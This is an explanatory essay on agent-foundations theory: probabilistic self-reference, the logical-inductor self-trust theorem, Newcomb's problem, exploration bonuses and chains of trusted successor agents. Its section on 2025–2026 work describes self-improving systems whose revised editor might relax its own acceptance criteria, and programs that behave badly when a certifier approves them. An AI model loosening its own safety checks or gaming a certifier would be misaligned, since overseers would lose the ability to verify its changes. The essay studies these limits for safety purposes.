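Tarski's theorem makes exact self-knowledge about truth impossible. No consistent theory that includes arithmetic can define truth for all of its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that says of itself that it isn't true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in the theorem. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) They replaced truth with probability and required a reasoner to know its own probabilities only approximately. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

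if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the reasoner's probability for a sentence φ lies in some open interval, the reasoner is certain that it does. A coherent assignment of probabilities can provably satisfy this condition for every sentence, including sentences about the probabilities themselves.

To see how it avoids the paradox, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". Suppose P(G) were 0.7. The reasoner would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and therefore that G is true, which would make P(G) equal to 1. Any other value below 1 leads to the same contradiction, so P(G) must be 1. The reasoner is therefore certain of G, even though G is false. But its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive number, because it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on.

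The interval has to exclude its endpoints. A comment under *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version with a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b on the left-hand side, which can't hold. If P(φ) were exactly 0.5, setting both a and b to 0.5 would require the reasoner to be certain that a number lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.5.

The result shows that such probabilities exist but doesn't show how to compute them. It also gives a reasoner self-knowledge but not yet self-trust, because a reasoner can know its own probabilities to any precision and still have bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

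### What the self-trust theorem promises

A logical inductor is a computer program that simulates a betting market to set prices for mathematical sentences. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, proves two theorems about how the inductor's prices at stage n relate to its prices at a later stage f(n).

The first is "no expected net update", which means that the price of a sentence now is close to the price the inductor expects it to have later, on average. Ordinary probability works the same way. A detective who thinks there is a 50% chance that Miss Scarlet is guilty can't also expect the next clue, on average, to raise that to 60%.

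*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this alone isn't trust. Suppose the inductor prices φ at 0.5 and expects the later price to be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Its current price equals the average later price, but it might also believe that φ is false whenever the later price is 0.9 and true whenever it is 0.1. It would then expect its later self to be wrong every time.

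The self-trust theorem excludes this. For a sentence φ and a threshold p, it states that

Eₙ[ 1(φ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φ) > p) ].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation at stage n, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind tests whether the later price is above p, rising from 0 to 1 as that price goes from p to p + δ. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, it is 0 for any price up to 0.90, one half at 0.905, and 1 from 0.91 upwards. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Roughly, conditional on its later price for φ being above 0.9, the inductor's present price for φ is at least about 0.9.

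The blurred edge is needed for sentences that refer to their own later price. Let φ be "the price of φ at stage f(n) is at most 0.9". If the price is above 0.9, φ is false, so the theorem would fail with a sharp edge. A logical inductor keeps the price of such a sentence very close to 0.9, where the blurred test gives it almost no weight.

The theorem is about an agent's later beliefs and doesn't guarantee that its later choices will be good. If the agent is in fact going to two-box, a good inductor will eventually assign a low probability to the sentence "the agent one-boxes", and its earlier stages will defer to that probability, accurately predicting a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent could likewise completely trust its later beliefs, including a belief that it takes the $5.

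The theorem also doesn't control what the agent believes about two-boxing when two-boxing is very improbable, and the misled agent bases its decision on an event that improbable. Both sides of the inequality include the probability that the condition holds, so if that probability is 10^-12, neither side can be much above 10^-12. At any stage where the permitted error is still one in a billion, the inequality therefore holds whatever the inductor believes given that condition.

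Exact deference has a further problem, even for human reasoners. In *Evidence*, Kevin Dorst describes engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois thinks the evidence supports low confidence, and Hiedi thinks it supports high confidence. Mil isn't sure which, if either, is right, and has middling confidence. Dorst argues that Mil may be perfectly rational, because people can reasonably be unsure what their evidence supports.

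Under a rule of exact deference, evidence could never support being unsure what the evidence supports. The rule requires Mil, on the supposition that her evidence supports a particular set of probabilities X, to adopt X. On that supposition she is certain that X is the right set, so X itself must give probability 1 to X being right. An inequality with some tolerance, as in the self-trust theorem, leaves more room for uncertainty about what the evidence supports.

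### Work on successors in 2025 and 2026

More recent work examines when an agent, or the people who run it, can accept a change to the agent's own code. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for volunteers to study the tiling problem, defines the problem as working out when a predecessor will choose to modify its successor. In this setting, a predecessor trusts its successor's choices if it could change how the successor decides but doesn't want to.

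There is still no general way to prove that an agent can be trusted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no program can correctly certify, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. The argument uses programs that can refer to their own code. Such a program could, for instance, run the certifier on itself, then behave badly if the verdict is favourable and well if it isn't. Better tests can't solve this. The certifier can offer guarantees only if it runs each proposal for a limited time and chooses from a finite list of proposals. The result is about the worst case, so an agent may still be able to certify many ordinary changes.

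Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current self-improving systems run tests instead, because such proofs aren't available. In its experiments, the program that makes the edits stays fixed and only the program being edited changes. The problem is harder when the editor changes too. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a revised editor might relax the criteria for accepting later changes, so guarantees that held for the old editor need checking again. How well they last over many successive revisions is an open question.

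In *Abram Demski*, a description of his research programme, Demski writes that there are still fundamental unknowns about how one agent can trust another. One researcher who worked on the Löbian approach to tiling has lost interest in it because probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

### Plans of many steps

The arithmetic of a long plan shows why Mennen worried about agents that trust themselves too little. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent, it completes a plan of 100 steps with probability

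0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a 100-step plan pays $1,000,000 if every step goes right and nothing otherwise, and the agent could instead take $500,000 now. If the agent assumes a 1% chance of error per step, it values the plan at about $366,000 and takes the $500,000. If its true error rate is one in a million, the plan was worth about $999,900. An agent that treats its future self as less competent than it really is gives up plans it could easily have carried out.

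The conflict between one-boxing and planning is mild when the agent has little doubt about the predictor's axioms. In the model of the boxes, the agent one-boxes as long as s is above a balance point, which depends on d, its prior probability that the axioms are inconsistent. The table gives the balance point when the agent would certainly two-box if the axioms were inconsistent (t = 1), and the chance of completing a plan if every step has an error rate equal to that balance point. Like the model, the calculations from here on are illustrations and don't come from a published source.

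| d | Balance point for s | 100 steps go right | 1,000,000 steps go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in a billion | 99.99999% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 99,000 | 99.9% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 1 in 999 | 90% | Practically never |

An agent whose d is one in a million could therefore doubt itself enough to one-box and still plan a million steps ahead. Doing both becomes harder when its plans are longer or its axioms are more doubtful.

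No fixed amount of doubt is acceptable for a plan with no end. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a system that proposes a change to itself at every step and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate's error rates must add up to a finite total for the system to have a positive chance of never accepting a harmful change. This rules out even a constant rate of one in a trillion but allows a rate of 0.01/n² at step n, which gives about a 98% chance of never making an error if errors are independent. By step 3,200, however, that rate is below one in a billion. An agent this sure of all its choices, including its choice of boxes, would by then be sure enough for the argument for two-boxing to work.

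Errors need not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's code contains a flaw that makes half of its choices wrong, and otherwise it never errs. Each choice then has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, but the chance of completing a 100-step plan is 99%, compared with 61% if the errors were independent. This kind of doubt only slightly lowers the agent's estimated chance of completing a long plan, but it still gives s = 0.005 in Newcomb's problem, which is more than enough to justify one-boxing.

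But the protection disappears as the agent builds up a good record, because each correct choice is evidence against the flaw. After 30 correct choices in a row, the agent should put the chance of a flaw at about one in a hundred billion, which brings s down to about five in a trillion. If it still thinks it would certainly two-box against an inconsistent predictor, the argument for two-boxing works again.

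### A bonus for unlikely actions

One remedy keeps the agent from becoming too sure of any choice by rewarding it for unlikely ones. A forum commenter proposed that the agent take the action a that maximises

E[U | A() = a] − T log Pr[A() = a],

where T is a small positive constant. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the last term is a bonus. It is nothing for an action that the agent is certain to take, about 6.9T for one with a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8T for one in a million. As the probability approaches zero, the bonus grows without limit.

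The proposal came out of a discussion of agents that treat a contradiction as infinitely valuable, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. The commenter started writing an explanation of why this couldn't work with probabilities, but ended up convinced that it could. With probabilities, the expected payoff of an action becomes gradually less stable as the action's probability falls, with no sharp line between possible and impossible actions. The bonus makes the agent take the action before the expected payoff becomes too unstable.

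In Newcomb's problem, the agent with d = 10^-6 and t = 1 again settles where the two actions look equally good, if its probabilities follow what it does. But the bonus now counts towards two-boxing.

| T | How often the agent two-boxes if the axioms are consistent | Average cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Once in a billion games | A tenth of a cent |
| $100,000 | Once in about 18,500 games | $54 |

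At T = $100,000, for example, two-boxing is worth about $19,000 at the point where the agent settles, and the bonus adds about $981,000.

With the smaller T, the agent relies on the expected payoff of two-boxing even though it two-boxes only once in a billion games, and an engine's estimates are least reliable for such rare events. A larger T keeps two-boxing common enough for the engine to estimate its payoff, although the smaller T looks far better.

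A larger T lowers the agent's expected payoff more in a long plan. When two actions differ in value by L, the agent takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(L/T)). Suppose the 100-step plan that pays $1,000,000 offers two actions at each step, and the wrong one ends the plan with nothing. With T = $1, the agent practically never errs. With T = $100,000, it errs at the last step about once in 22,000 tries and completes the whole plan 99.5% of the time.

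With T = $200,000, the agent almost never completes the plan. Its chance of error is only 0.7% at the last step but grows at earlier steps, because possible later errors make the plan worth less and so reduce the advantage of the right action. The agent then chooses wrongly more often, which lowers the plan's value further at the steps before. With 50 steps still to go, the plan is worth less than 1% of its payoff, and the agent chooses almost at random. If the chance of error were 0.7% at every step, the agent would complete the plan about 50% of the time.

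T therefore has to suit the stakes. An agent with T = $100,000 that chooses between $5 and $10 will choose almost at random. The commenter suggested letting T shrink towards zero as the agent's estimates improve. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) derives a related rule, in which an agent weighs the payoff it expects against a penalty for departing from some standard pattern of behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent simply maximises expected utility, as it does here when T is zero.

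The bonus can also backfire in a single game. If the engine wrongly gives s = 10^-12, two-boxing already looks $999 better, and the bonus makes it look better still. The rule helps only if the engine's value for s already accounts for the agent following the rule. Like the chicken rule and exploration, the bonus makes the agent take actions because they are improbable, so a troll that punishes the agent for using either of those could also punish it for using the bonus.

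The estimators then available for agents that reason about themselves also posed a technical problem. They were randomized, and the commenter found no way to keep their conditional estimates stable. The commenter later discovered deterministic estimators, which allowed the simple rule to work. The agent's own calculation then produced the occasional unlikely action, without randomness added by hand.

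### Committing to a weaker theory

Mennen later proposed a remedy that removes the agent's doubt about the predictor without changing the agent's trust in itself. A program with strong axioms can choose to use weaker ones for any reasoning that another program has to rely on. The other program must be able to tell that it has done this, so the stronger program should commit early, after a calculation short enough for the other to repeat.

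If the predictor wants the agent to one-box, it can commit to a theory that the agent knows is sound, run the agent's code, and predict whatever the run produces. This takes very little logic, since someone who has run a program once can predict that it will give the same output again. The agent runs the predictor up to the commitment, concludes that the prediction will be right, and one-boxes. The agent still has to choose quickly enough for the predictor to finish the run.

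In the successful case in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor in PA. Mennen's proposal gives the agent the same confidence in the predictor that it has in that case. Even an agent that uses only PA could have this confidence, because PA proves that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, and a few axioms are enough to trace a program's run.

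In the model, the commitment sets d to zero. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 for any s above zero, so the agent can have any degree of confidence in itself.

The proposal also depends on the predictor's cooperation, which the agent can't force. If the predictor keeps searching for proofs in ZFC, the agent has to rely on its own probability that ZFC is consistent. Mennen thought that an agent might one-box if this probability were high enough. He considered the problem somewhat unfair if the predictor's reasoning is sound but the agent doesn't believe so strongly enough, because the agent is then expected to get good results when its beliefs are false. A commenter liked the proposal but asked how a program would know when to use it, and whether there was an easy way to tell that another agent reasons in a more limited system.

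The same idea lets an agent trust a long line of successors. In the chain of levels above PA, an agent at level 3 can have only three generations of successors. Mennen extends the levels to the infinite ordinals. The first of these, ω, comes after every whole number, and the theory at level ω proves that the theory at each finite level is sound. An agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, so it can wait until it builds that successor to decide how many more generations the chain needs. An agent at level ω + ω can also put off deciding when to fix that number. Every such chain must end, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, but Mennen didn't regard this as a serious obstacle, since the chain can be astronomically long.

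A later agent in the chain can use its predecessors' results even though it can't prove that their stronger theories are sound. Each agent marks its results with the lowest level at which it has checked them. If an agent at level 10 checks a calculation at level 3 and marks it "3", any successor above level 3 can accept the result without repeating the proof. Successors can't use results about their own soundness, however. For example, "The theory at level 7 is sound" needs a mark above 7, so the agent at level 7 can't accept it.

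### High self-trust without error

The reply under Mennen's first post set a standard for any remedy: an agent should be able to trust itself with high probability without being wrong to do so. Confidence that is accurate before the agent decides may not stay accurate, because it can change the decision, as it does for the misled agent.

An agent with s = 10^-12 meets this standard if it believes that its choice doesn't depend on whether the axioms are consistent, so that t is also 10^-12. It one-boxes, as it expected. It can also be confident in a long plan, because with an error rate of one in a trillion at each step, it has about one chance in a million of failing somewhere in a million steps.
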